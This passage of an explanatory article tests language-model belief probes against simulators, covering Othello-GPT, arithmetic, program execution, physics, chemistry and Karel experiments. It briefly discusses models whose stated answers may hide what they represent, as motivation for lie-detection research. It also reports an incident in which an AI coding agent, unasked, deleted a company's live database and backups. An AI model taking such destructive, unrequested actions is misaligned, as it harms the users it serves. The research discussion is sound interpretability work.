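# Using programs, physics and chemistry to test methods that read a model's beliefs

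## Board states, beliefs about the world, and how a probe reads them

Belief decoding is the attempt to find out what a language model takes to be true by examining the numbers it computes, instead of relying only on the text it writes. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small statistical model fitted to those numbers. To test a probe, they need cases where they already know the right answer. They can generate as many of these as they want from a board game, but they have very few for most claims about the world. Computer programs, physical systems and chemical reactions fall in between, because software can calculate some facts about them but not other, closely related facts.

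### Hidden states and probes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "aardvark". To compute these probabilities, the model turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer in a stack revises that list using the lists for earlier tokens. A hidden state is the list at one token position after one layer. It has a few hundred numbers in a small research model and thousands in a large one.

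These numbers come without labels. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that a model follows the moves of a board game and that its hidden state has only three numbers, x = (0.9, −0.2, 0.4). A linear probe for the question "is square E6 occupied?" consists of three weights and an offset, say w = (2, 1, −1) and b = −0.5, and computes

w·x + b = 2(0.9) + 1(−0.2) − 1(0.4) − 0.5 = 0.7.

A positive result means "occupied" and a negative one "empty". A researcher collects hidden states from thousands of positions, labels each one "occupied" or "empty", and runs an optimiser to find the weights that best separate the two groups. The probe's score is its accuracy on new positions. A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. It can detect more complicated patterns, but it can also do more of the computation itself, so its successes are weaker evidence about the model.

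The probe receives only the hidden state, not the moves. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. A probe is one kind of decoder, which is any method that turns hidden states into a claim about what the model represents. A fact is decodable if a probe can recover it, but the model may not use it, since later layers can ignore information that the network carries.

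### Othello-GPT

The experiment that made this approach well known used the game of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the mover's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its only input was lists of moves, written with 60 tokens, one for each playable square. It was not given the board, the rules or the colours of the discs. After training on 20 million games of random legal play, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory alone could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that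 opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network represented the state of the board by fitting probes that classify each square as black, white or empty. A move list shows directly whether a square is occupied, but not the colour of its disc, which may have turned over several times since it was played. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Nonlinear probes brought the error down to 1.7% at the best layer, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network never got below 25%. The gap between the trained and untrained networks matters most, because a probe that merely reconstructed the board from traces of the moves should have worked on both.

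That made the board decodable. To find out whether the network used it, Li and colleagues edited it. They took a game in progress, chose one square, and nudged the hidden state until the probe reported a different content for that square:

x′ ← x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures the distance between the probe's reading and the altered board, and α is the step size. They repeated the edit at each later layer and then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Without the edit, the predictions contained 2.68 errors per case on average (illegal moves included or legal ones left out). With it, they contained 0.12. In a further 1,000 cases the altered board was one that no legal game can reach, and there the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network had never met a game leading to such a board, so it can hardly have looked up the answer.

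A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The network codes a disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, so the code for a black disc switches with every turn. Once they relabelled the squares this way, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. Editing the board state also became simpler, because adding the probe's vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer left only 0.10 errors per case. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, ran the Othello test on seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the board layout.

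Some of the original scores look weaker today. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that guessing the board only from which player placed each disc, and ignoring flips, gets 80% of squares right. The linear black/white probe scores 74%, so it gives no evidence that the network had computed anything. The "mine/yours" probe does give evidence, because it scores 99% against a comparable baseline of 81%. Who placed a disc is a surface cue, which is something written in the input that lets a probe guess the answer even if the model has not computed it.

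The network does more than represent the board. Nanda and colleagues found that near the end of a game it often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable, and that in some positions no layer holds a fully correct board. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58. They also cite an experiment by Vafa and colleagues in which a version trained on championship games accepts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same board. Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can play legally and have a decodable board while still relying on memorised statistics of its training games.

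### What the program contributed

All of this work depended on a short program that replays a list of moves and outputs the board. It labelled every square in every position correctly, with very little computation. It also listed the legal moves on boards that cannot occur in play, which was necessary to score the second set of edits. A program like this, which computes the answer to a question from a full description of the case, is called a simulator. A checkable question is one that an available simulator can answer under stated assumptions. Because the simulator's labels are exact, a wrong reading must come from the probe or the network.

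A software company might care more about a change that a coding model has proposed to its database software. The engineers want to know whether the model represents the claim "this change will lose customers' data" as true. Whether the claim is true depends on the code, but also on what customers have stored, which servers receive the update first, whether the backups work, and how fast someone reacts if they don't. Running the change on a copy of the database shows only whether it deletes records from that copy. Whether the change will lose customers' data is an open-world question, because no available program can determine the answer. The company can deploy the change and wait, but that yields one label at a time, and only for changes that somebody judged safe enough to deploy.

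Herrmann and Levinstein draw the same boundary for belief decoding in general. Researchers can measure a decoder's accuracy only on claims whose truth they already know. That excludes "climate change will cause a global economic recession by 2050" and most of economics and philosophy, which are among the subjects where people would most want a reading. Even on settled facts, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online, so a decoder may be tracking one of those instead. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes built by Azaria and Mitchell were tracking something other than truth. The probes had separated true from false statements with high accuracy on data without negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%,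 even after some training on other negated sentences.

### True state, model's estimate, stated answer

The word "belief" can obscure the difference between three things, and that difference matters for every test of a probe. The true state is what is the case, such as the discs on the board, the correct sum, or whether the data was lost. The model's estimate is the conclusion its computation has reached about that state, whether right or wrong. The stated answer is the text the model outputs.

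In Othello-GPT, the true board state and the model's estimate of it nearly always agree. This makes the game convenient to study but limits what we can learn from it. A probe trained on a simulator's labels is trained to predict the true state, whereas a belief decoder should output the model's estimate. If the model is almost never wrong, these outputs are almost always the same, so we can't tell from a high score which one the probe is reading.

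*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) lists confusing a statement's truth with a model's belief about it among the field's flawed assumptions. Its example is "The city of Bissau is in Congo". Anyone with a map can label the sentence false, but the model may never have seen Bissau mentioned in training and may have no estimate of whether the sentence is true. A probe trained to output "false" for such sentences may just reproduce the researchers' labels.

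Arithmetic lets researchers test whether a probe reads the model's answer or the correct one, because small models make mistakes and the right answer is easy to compute. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, additions of three-digit numbers and recorded the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer. They trained one probe to predict the first digit of the model's answer and another to predict the first digit of the correct sum. For example, if the model answers 737 to 652 + 185, which is 837, the first probe should predict 7 and the second 8. They chose 800 additions so that the model was right on about half of them, which means a probe that copied the model's answer would have scored only about 50% against the correct digit. In the deeper layers, both probes scored above 90%.

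The probe's reading doesn't establish that the model "believes" 837 while printing 737, because the probe might have done the addition itself from the two numbers in the question. Sun and colleagues checked this at layer 5, where they could already recover the digits of both numbers with accuracies between 88% and 100%. They could not read the correct sum until many layers later, which suggests that the model's own processing had contributed something. They do not claim that the model holds a clean copy of the right answer. They think it more likely that the hidden state contains partial and noisy information about the sum, and that training teaches the probe to refine it. If so, a reading of 8 shows that the model had information from which the right answer could be worked out, but not that it had arrived at 8.

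The problem is worse when a model is confidently wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares ways of telling correct answers from incorrect ones on *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Measures taken from a model's output probabilities score between 0.44 and 0.64, which is close to guessing, while probes trained on truth labels score between 0.80 and 0.94. The paper's explanation is that the model asserts the misconception with confidence, so its output reflects its belief and not whether that belief is correct. If so, the probes' higher score is a reason to doubt that they read beliefs, because a probe that did should label a misconception as true when the model believes it.

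### Why anyone wants the estimate

Asking a model is the simplest way to learn what it takes to be true, but its answers may not be honest. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, gives the usual reasons. Models learn to continue human writing, and people often write false things. Later training on human ratings can make models less honest still. The worry is greatest when a system has information that its users lack and cannot check, which the researcher Paul Christiano and his organisation ARC describe as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Herrmann and Levinstein give a more everyday example, in which a model that conducts job interviews might rely on an applicant's race or gender but give quite different reasons for its recommendation.

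Some evidence suggests that models carry information missing from their answers. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes questions that a model never answered correctly in 1,000 attempts, even though a probe on its hidden states ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate.

Such knowledge is hidden to varying degrees. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half contained one change that broke the logic. The model answered YES every time, but a probe trained on other logical structures gave a randomly chosen valid conclusion a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one in 96% of comparisons. The model's own output scores also contained much of this information. Its score for YES was always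 higher than its score for NO, but the gap tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid, and the size of the gap alone ranked the pairs correctly 89% of the time. Requiring a larger gap for a YES answer raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%.

Most of the "hidden" verdict could thus be read from the output scores, and for the 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, the probe had almost no advantage over the margin. The margin also helps with the ambiguity about what a probe reads. The margin was not trained on truth labels, so when it agrees with the probe, we have better reason to think that the verdict belongs to the model. But this test also used conclusions whose validity the experimenters knew by construction.

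There is no such answer key for the database change. The engineers would have a decoder with a good record on checkable questions and would want to apply it to an open-world one. Experiments on Othello cannot show whether that is wise, because a program can settle every question about the state of the board. A partially simulable domain, in which some questions are checkable and closely related ones are not, is closer to the engineers' situation. Program execution, physics and chemistry are such domains, and researchers already probe models for the values of program variables, much as they probed for discs in Othello. The open question is how far a decoder's success on questions that a simulator can settle justifies trusting it on neighbouring questions that no simulator can settle.

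## Deciding which questions a simulator can settle

A domain is a set of cases together with a set of questions about them. The cases might be scripts on a server, balls in flight or molecules. The domain is partially simulable if it meets two conditions:

- For some of the questions, an available simulator computes the answer from a full description of the case, within a known error and at an affordable cost.
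- For other questions about the same cases, no available simulator does this, although the answers depend on some of the same facts.

The shared facts matter. Without them, anyone could create a partially simulable domain by adding questions about recessions to a set of Othello games.

Because the definition says "available", whether a question is checkable depends on a particular team's tools, data and budget. An open-world question can become checkable when somebody writes a better simulator or takes a missing measurement. So before fitting any probe, researchers need to list the questions they care about, how they would get the answer to each, and what they would have to assume. Otherwise, they can easily collect labels for one question, such as whether a change deletes records from a test copy, and report results on another, such as whether customers will lose data.

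### Four grades of answer

Some answers can be computed exactly. An interpreter, the program that executes code, gives the correct value of a variable as long as the description of the case is complete and the interpreter has no bugs. The Othello program also computes its boards exactly.

Other answers are numerical approximations with an error that researchers can control. To find where a planet will be in a year, an orbit integrator divides the year into short steps, computes the gravitational pull at each one and moves the planet accordingly. The result is slightly off because the pull changes during a step. With fourth-order integrators, which are common, halving the step cuts the error about sixteenfold. If a run with one-hour steps and a run with half-hour steps differ by 15 km, the finer run is therefore off by about 1 km. Shortening the step further reduces the error until the computer's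 rounding error becomes larger than the error from the steps.

A calculation from an approximate theory has an error that more computing does not remove. For example, a standard formula for air resistance makes the force proportional to the square of the speed, with a fixed coefficient for each shape. Real coefficients vary with speed, spin and surface, so even an exact solution of the equation gives the wrong landing point for a real ball. When labels come from such a theory, a disagreement between a probe's output and a label may be due to an error in the label, the probe or the network.

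For the remaining questions there is only measurement: someone has to look, ask or wait. These are the open-world questions.

A single domain can contain all four grades. The script below deletes old backup files.

```
1  limit = 10                      # days
2  files = list_files("/backup")   # each has a name and an age
3  old = []
4  for f in files:
5      if f.age > limit:
6          old.append(f)
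7  n = len(old)
8  for f in old:
9      delete(f)
```

If the folder holds five files aged 2, 9, 10, 11 and 40 days, n is 2 after line 7. Other questions about the same nine lines are much harder.

| Question | How to get the answer | What it depends on besides the script |
|---|---|---|
| What is the value of n after line 7? | Exact: run it in an interpreter | The files in the folder and their ages |
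| Which files will it delete? | Exact: run it on a copy | Also permissions, and whether other programs change the folder during the run |
| Do the tests pass? | Exact: run the tests | The tests and the software versions |
| Does it spare every file aged ten days or less, in any folder? | Exact: a proof for this script, but no method that works for all scripts | Whether the recorded ages are right |
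| In random folders of a stated kind, how often does it delete more than half the files? | Controlled approximation: 10,000 trial runs give a standard error of at most half a percentage point | The stated distribution of file ages |
| How long will it take on the live server? | Approximate theory: number of files times a typical deletion time | Disk speed and whatever else the server is doing |
| Can anyone restore the files tomorrow? | Measurement: try it | Other copies, and the hosting company's rules |
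| Is this what the user wanted? | Measurement: ask the user | The user's intentions |
| Will anyone lose data they need? | Measurement: wait | Who needs which file, and when |

"Do the tests pass?" has an exact answer, but people often use it as a stand-in for "Does the code work?", and test results are an imperfect label for that.

The questions about a thrown object run through the same grades:

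- How far does it travel in a vacuum over flat ground? The formula v²·sin(2θ)/g gives the answer exactly, where v is the launch speed, θ the launch angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 metres per second and 45 degrees, the distance is 40.8 metres.
- How far does it travel under a stated law of air resistance? A numerical integrator gives the answer to any accuracy that anyone is likely to need.
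- How far will a particular spinning football travel? The calculation now relies on an approximate theory of drag and lift.
- Where did the football land on a gusty afternoon? Someone has to measure it, unless they recorded the wind along its whole path.

A molecule of aspirin gives a similar list:

- How many hydrogen atoms does it have? Its formula, C₉H₈O₄, gives the exact answer, 8.
- What energy does a chosen approximate theory assign to it? A program can repeat its calculation until the result stops changing to the desired number of digits.
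- What is its actual energy? The same program supplies an estimate, but its accuracy depends on the theory.
- Will it cause a stomach bleed in a given patient? No available simulator can settle this.

### Undecidable and unaffordable questions

A person can prove that the script above never deletes a recent file, whatever the folder contains. Only files that pass the check on line 5 enter the list `old`, and line 9 deletes only files in that list. But no program can correctly determine, for every possible script, whether it could delete a recent file.

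The obstacle is the halting problem, which is deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program solves it in every case. Suppose a checker H always gave the right verdict. Then someone could write a program D that takes a program's text and uses H to check whether that program stops when run on its own text. D loops forever if the verdict is "stops" and stops if the verdict is "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of H's verdict, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right.

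The same problem arises when checking whether a program deletes files. For any program P that deletes nothing, we can write a script that runs P and then deletes yesterday's backup. This script deletes a recent file if and only if P stops, so a perfect checker for deletions would also solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Properties of the program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", are still easy to check.

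Undecidability rules out only a method that works for all programs, so it is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. If a script will delete a recent file from a given folder, running it for long enough will show this, but if it never will, it may run forever, and waiting can't prove that the file is safe. Practical analysis tools accept one kind of error, for example by flagging every script that might delete a recent file, including some harmless ones. Researchers who label programs by running them set a time limit and usually discard any that haven't finished, so their score for a probe applies only to programs that stop quickly.

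The amount of computation needed imposes a similar limit on real computers. Their memory is finite, so a program that stays within it must eventually stop or return to an earlier configuration, and in principle someone could find out whether it halts. But just 300 bits of memory have 2³⁰⁰ possible configurations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### How far ahead a chaotic system can be computed

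In a chaotic system, such as a pendulum hanging from another pendulum, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a review of the subject, describe the growth with a number λ, the Lyapunov exponent, which is the average rate at which very small errors increase. An initial error δ becomes roughly δ·exp(λt) after time t. If the largest acceptable error is Δ, the prediction remains useful until a time T at which

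δ·exp(λT) = Δ, so T = (1/λ)·ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose λ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and Δ = 0.1. The error can then grow by a factor of 100,000 before the prediction fails, so the horizon is ln(100,000), or about 11.5 time units. An instrument a thousand times more precise reduces δ to 10⁻⁹ and extends the horizon by only 6.9, to 18.4. If errors grew in proportion to time, the same instrument would extend the horizon a thousandfold. Doubling the original horizon to 23 requires a measurement 100,000 times more precise.

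*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) reports a conventional limit of two or three Lyapunov times, where one Lyapunov time is 1/λ. The formula gives this horizon when the acceptable error is only 7 to 20 times the initial error, so the convention suits rough measurements. According to the paper, the horizon also depends on the algorithm and the accuracy of the computation.

The accuracy of the computation matters most when a researcher makes up the case. A written problem can specify a double pendulum's starting angles exactly, so there is no measurement error, but the computer still rounds its numbers, usually to about 16 digits. Setting δ = 10⁻¹⁶ in the example gives a horizon of about 34.5, provided the integrator's errors are equally small. Using more digits extends the horizon but takes more computation. A simulator can therefore check answers about an imaginary pendulum over a much longer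 time than answers about a real one, whose starting angles must be measured.

The formula is only a rough guide. As *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times* explains, λ is an average, so the horizon varies from one starting state to another. In turbulence, where large and small eddies change at very different rates, the horizon may be unrelated to λ. A more direct test is to run the simulator from two starting states that differ by δ and discard the labels after the point where the runs differ by more than Δ. Some questions can still be settled after that point. Without friction, the pendulum's total energy never changes, so it is known at any later time even when the pendulum's position is not.

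Weather forecasting shows how hard it is to locate such a limit. Meteorologists have long held that the weather on a particular day can be forecast only about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenged this with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. The researchers took forecasts for 2020, a year whose weather was already on record, and adjusted their starting states to make them as accurate as possible. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts retained some skill beyond 30 days. The same starting states reduced the error by at most 21% in a different model, Pangu-Weather, so part of the gain came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. It is still unknown whether forecasters could find such starting states in time to use them. The experiment therefore casts doubt on a firm two-week limit,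 but it doesn't yet give us a way to check claims about next month's weather.

### Missing facts and unstated wishes

Many questions are beyond a simulator simply because nobody has given it the necessary facts. In December 2021, a script similar to the one above destroyed research data on a supercomputer in Japan. Kyoto University's *Data loss in storage* (2021) put the loss at about 77 terabytes, in 34 million files belonging to 14 groups. For four of the groups, there was no backup of the lost files.

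The supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, explained the cause in a letter that the technology news site The Stack translated. The backup script contained a command to delete log files older than ten days. The company had renamed a variable to make the script easier to read, then installed the new version while the old one was still running. The computer loaded the new text partway through, which left variables undefined, and the command deleted users' files instead of the logs. Running either version alone from start to finish would presumably have shown nothing wrong. A simulator would have needed to include the update during the run to predict the loss.

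In a more recent case, from April 2026, an AI coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, sent a command to the hosting company Railway that deleted the storage volume holding PocketOS's live database. According to Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, users who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions sent through the programming interface, as this one was, took effect immediately. Someone reading the command would have had to know Railway's rules to tell whether the deletion would take effect immediately.

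According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026), PocketOS's founder said that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, so one command deleted both. Railway first indicated that it could not recover them. But within days it had restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway also keeps copies at other sites in case of disaster. A researcher who labelled the case "data lost" on the first day would have had to change the label that week, although the command was the same.

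More facts would not settle whether the user wanted the deletion. Abdelwahab writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, and that the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. A simulator with every physical detail could at best predict the consequences of the deletion. Someone would still have to say which consequences the user's request allowed, and the user may never have considered the matter.

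"Data they need" raises the same difficulty. Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems* advised users that they might have to make their own copies of important files. A script can compute a file's age, but the file's importance depends on what people plan to do with it. Researchers can create labels by replacing "needed" with something measurable, such as "opened within the next year". But a user might need a file two years later, so a probe that predicts which files will be opened within a year has not been shown to predict which files are needed.

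### Verification and validation

Engineers who base decisions on simulations distinguish two ways a simulation can be wrong, and they test for these through verification and validation. Verification means checking whether the programmers implemented the mathematical model correctly and how large the numerical error is. Validation means checking whether the model accurately represents the real world. These definitions come from *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (2024), a set of webinar slides from ICCVAM, a US government committee on alternatives to animal testing.

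A program that outputs 40.8 metres for the throw in a vacuum passes verification. If someone uses it to predict the flight of a table-tennis ball, it fails validation, because air resistance stops the ball far short of that. Checking the code would not reveal the problem, so someone has to throw a ball and measure how far it goes.

Such measurements cover only a limited range of cases. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) uses the term "domain of validation" for the region of inputs in which a simulation's results compare well with the data or theory chosen for comparison. It distinguishes this region from the simulation's limits, beyond which the program does not function correctly. The limits are usually wider. For inputs within the limits but outside the domain of validation, the program still outputs numbers, which look the same as those engineers have checked.

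NASA developed the standard partly in response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During launch, a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle's wing. Engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a program for predicting how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The foam was about 400 times larger than the debris used to validate the program. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, but the engineers discounted the result, partly because they knew that Crater tended to overstate damage. That tendency had been established only within the validated range, and nobody knew how accurate the program was outside it or in which direction it would err.

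The standard does not forbid such use, but users who go beyond the permitted uses or the domains of verification and validation must attach a warning to the results. The warning must state which limit they exceeded, by how much, and the likely consequences for the results. Medical regulators also tie trust in a model to a particular purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) sets out the agency's approach to models based on physics and known mechanisms. In an earlier draft, quoted by RAPS (2022), a society for regulatory professionals, the agency complained that companies often failed to explain why a model was credible for its "context of use", meaning the model's role in answering a specific question. In that draft, the agency also asked for an analysis of applicability in addition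 to verification and validation.

The labels in a probe experiment need the same care. If the question concerns an imaginary ball that obeys stated equations, verification is enough, because the equations define the right answer. If it concerns a real ball, the simulator also needs validation for balls and speeds of that kind. Otherwise the probe may learn the simulator's mistakes, and a language model that has learned from reports of real throws may be marked wrong for a correct estimate. To guard against this, researchers can record how they obtained each label and how far the case lies outside the range where the simulator has been compared with measurements.

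## Reading program state in small models trained from scratch

Program execution is the partially simulable domain where labels are easiest to get, because an interpreter can output the exact program state (the values of all variables, or the full configuration) after every instruction. Researchers who train their own small model also know all the text it learned from, so they can check whether it could have copied the states from that text. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained their own model and used an interpreter to label the states. This experiment, which they first circulated in 2023, is a simple, complete example of the procedure, though their later work corrects part of it.

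### A robot on a grid

Karel is a teaching language from Stanford in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Jin and Rinard used 8×8 grids with obstacles and markers, and programs built from five operations. `move` advances the robot one space unless an obstacle blocks it, `turnRight` and `turnLeft` rotate it 90 degrees, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add and remove a marker on its space. They left out loops and conditions, so every operation produces exactly one new state.

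They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten operations and ran each one on five random grids. Each training example contained the five starting grids and their final grids, followed by the text of the program. The examples never included the intermediate grids. A transformer with 350 million parameters was trained to predict the next token of these examples.

To test the model, Jin and Rinard gave it 10,000 new sets of starting and final grids and had it write a program for each set. A program counted as correct if it turned all five starting grids in a set into the right final grids, even if it differed from the program that had produced those final grids. By the end of training, 92.4% of the model's programs were correct.

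Jin and Rinard obtained the labels for their probes by executing the programs the model wrote. At each operation, they recorded the model's hidden states, averaged over the layers into a single list of 1,024 numbers, then executed the operation and recorded the new program state. The labels are therefore exact even when the model's program is wrong. Jin and Rinard trained the probes to predict three features of the state: the direction the robot faces, its position relative to its starting point, and whether an obstacle is directly ahead.

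The model uses each hidden state to choose its next operation, but the label for that hidden state describes the robot after the operation. The probe therefore has to predict both the model's choice and its effect. This added difficulty helps explain why a probe with one hidden layer scores 79.1 on this "current" state but 83.6 on the state one operation earlier.

These scores are what Jin and Rinard call semantic content, the geometric mean of the probe's accuracies on the three features:

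semantic content = (direction × position × obstacle)^(1/3).

After the first operation of a program, for example, the linear probe is right about direction 46.7% of the time, position 85.0% and obstacles 73.7%, which gives a semantic content of 66.4. Four of the five operations leave the robot where it is, so if the five were equally common, a probe that always answered "it has not moved" would be right about position at least 80% of the time, and the linear probe would be at most 5 points better.

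At the end of training, semantic content over all operations was 63.2 for a linear probe, 79.1 for a probe with one hidden layer and 82.3 for a probe with two.

The scores also rose with the model's skill. The share of correct programs was only about 10% halfway through training and 25% at the three-quarter mark, then rose to over 90%. During the second half, semantic content and the share of correct programs were closely correlated, with R² between 0.82 and 0.90 depending on the probe. But Jin and Rinard took a snapshot only about every 5% of training, so each correlation rests on roughly ten points from one training run. Any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period would also correlate. A high score can mislead, too. About a fifth of the way through training, the model answered every task with nine `pickMarker` operations. Semantic content was sometimes high in this period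 because a robot that never moves or turns is easy to follow.

The model might also have recalled the states instead of working them out. A state in the middle of one program could be the final grid of a shorter program from the training data. But Jin and Rinard excluded programs with fewer than six operations, so the first five states of any program never appeared in training as final grids. The two-layer probe still got the robot's direction right 87% to 89% of the time on those states. Its accuracy on position fell from 93.3% after one operation to 74.9% after five, as expected if small errors accumulate during execution. Recall probably played some part, since the linear probe's accuracy on direction jumped from 51.5% to 59.9% at the sixth operation, the first depth at which the training data included final grids.

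### States that the program has not reached

Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict the robot's state one and two operations ahead, before the model had written those operations. They compared the probes' scores with those of a baseline that uses the robot's true current state as its prediction.

| | Current state | One operation later | Two operations later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
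| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Baseline | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

Only the probe for two operations ahead beats the baseline, and only by 1.7 points. The baseline is demanding because it is given the current state, while the probe has to decode it. Jin and Rinard also note that the baseline's accuracy falls much faster than the probes' as the number of operations ahead increases. They conclude that the hidden states contain information about operations the model hasn't written yet. That is plausible, but the final grids in the prompt already restrict where the robot can go, so the probe may be decoding the required destination rather than a planned route.

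### Did the probe run the program itself?

The hidden states might hold only the starting grids and a list of the operations written so far. A probe with two hidden layers could then learn the rules of Karel from its thousands of labelled examples and execute the list itself. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. If it is true, we could infer from a high score only that the probe can simulate Karel, not whether the model does.

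A common way to check what a probe learns by itself is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 for parts of speech. They gave words random labels and trained a second probe to predict them. If the second probe scores nearly as well as the original, the original may have memorised its labels. Jin and Rinard explain why this check would not work for Karel. Random labels for program states follow no rules, so even a probe that was excellent at executing programs would fail to predict them. The original probe could therefore pass the check even if it had executed the program itself.

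They instead changed what the operations mean while keeping the text and the hidden states the same. In the "flip" version of Karel, `turnRight` turns the robot left and `turnLeft` turns it right. In the "adversarial" version, `turnRight` moves the robot forward, `move` and `putMarker` turn it left, and `turnLeft` and `pickMarker` turn it right. The table follows the program "turnRight, move, turnLeft, move" for a robot that starts at (0,0) facing north, with no obstacles nearby.

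| Operation in the text | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (0,0), north | (0,0), north | (0,0), north |
| `turnRight` | (0,0), east | (0,0), west | (0,1), north |
| `move` | (1,0), east | (−1,0), west | (0,1), west |
| `turnLeft` | (1,0), north | (−1,0), north | (0,1), north |
| `move` | (1,1), north | (−1,1), north | (0,1), west |

Jin and Rinard executed the model's programs under each set of rules and trained new probes to predict the resulting states from the original hidden states. If those hidden states only record the text, a probe should learn any of the three sets of rules about equally well. If they contain the robot's state under the original rules, a probe for different rules should do worse, because it has to convert that state or rely on whatever text the hidden states record.

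The new probes did do worse. These are the scores for the current state, with drops calculated before rounding:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Drop | Adversarial | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 5.9 | 53.1 | 10.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 2.3 | 66.7 | 12.4 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 6.2 |

Jin and Rinard cite the drops as reason to reject the hypothesis that the hidden states record only text. But the drops are small compared with the scores. The best probe reaches 82.3 on the real language and 80.6 on a language the model has never encountered, so the 82.3 alone is much weaker evidence about the model than it appears.

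As the table of positions shows, the robot's path under flip is the mirror image of its original path unless an obstacle gets in the way. A probe that can recover the original state and the starting direction can therefore easily calculate the flipped state. When the probe is powerful, both accounts predict a high score under flip, so flip is a poor way to tell them apart, and the small drop does not show that the model contributed little.

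The adversarial drop has the opposite problem. In real Karel, `putMarker` and `pickMarker` don't change the robot's position or direction, so a probe doesn't need to account for them. In the adversarial version, they turn the robot, so the probe has to account for five operations instead of three. Jin and Rinard acknowledged in their follow-up work that this extra difficulty might explain the drop.

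They also identified a surface cue in the prompt, which included the final grids and so showed where the robot ended up under the original rules. This could help a probe for those rules more than a probe for the others. An appendix to the original paper reports a test without the cue, in which the researchers replaced the final grids with empty ones and fed the model random programs from the dataset. The drop for flip then shrank to 0.4 points for the linear probe, 0.1 with one hidden layer and 0.2 with two, while the adversarial drops were still 7.0, 12.2 and 12.5. The model had not been trained on prompts with empty final grids, so its hidden states may have been less orderly than usual. Still, given this result, the case against the text-only account rests mainly on the adversarial language, where the difference in difficulty is hardest to rule out.

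### A fairer alternative language

In the follow-up, Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, asked what an alternative language must be like for the drop to count as evidence. Let A(L, P) be a probe's accuracy when the model learned language L and the probe's labels come from language P. Write K for real Karel and K′ for the alternative. The contribution of the model's training is

A(K, K) − A(K′, K),

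because the probe's task is the same in both terms and only the model's training differs. Measuring the second term would mean training another model from scratch on K′. The cheaper experiment keeps the model and changes the probe's labels, which gives A(K, K) − A(K, K′).

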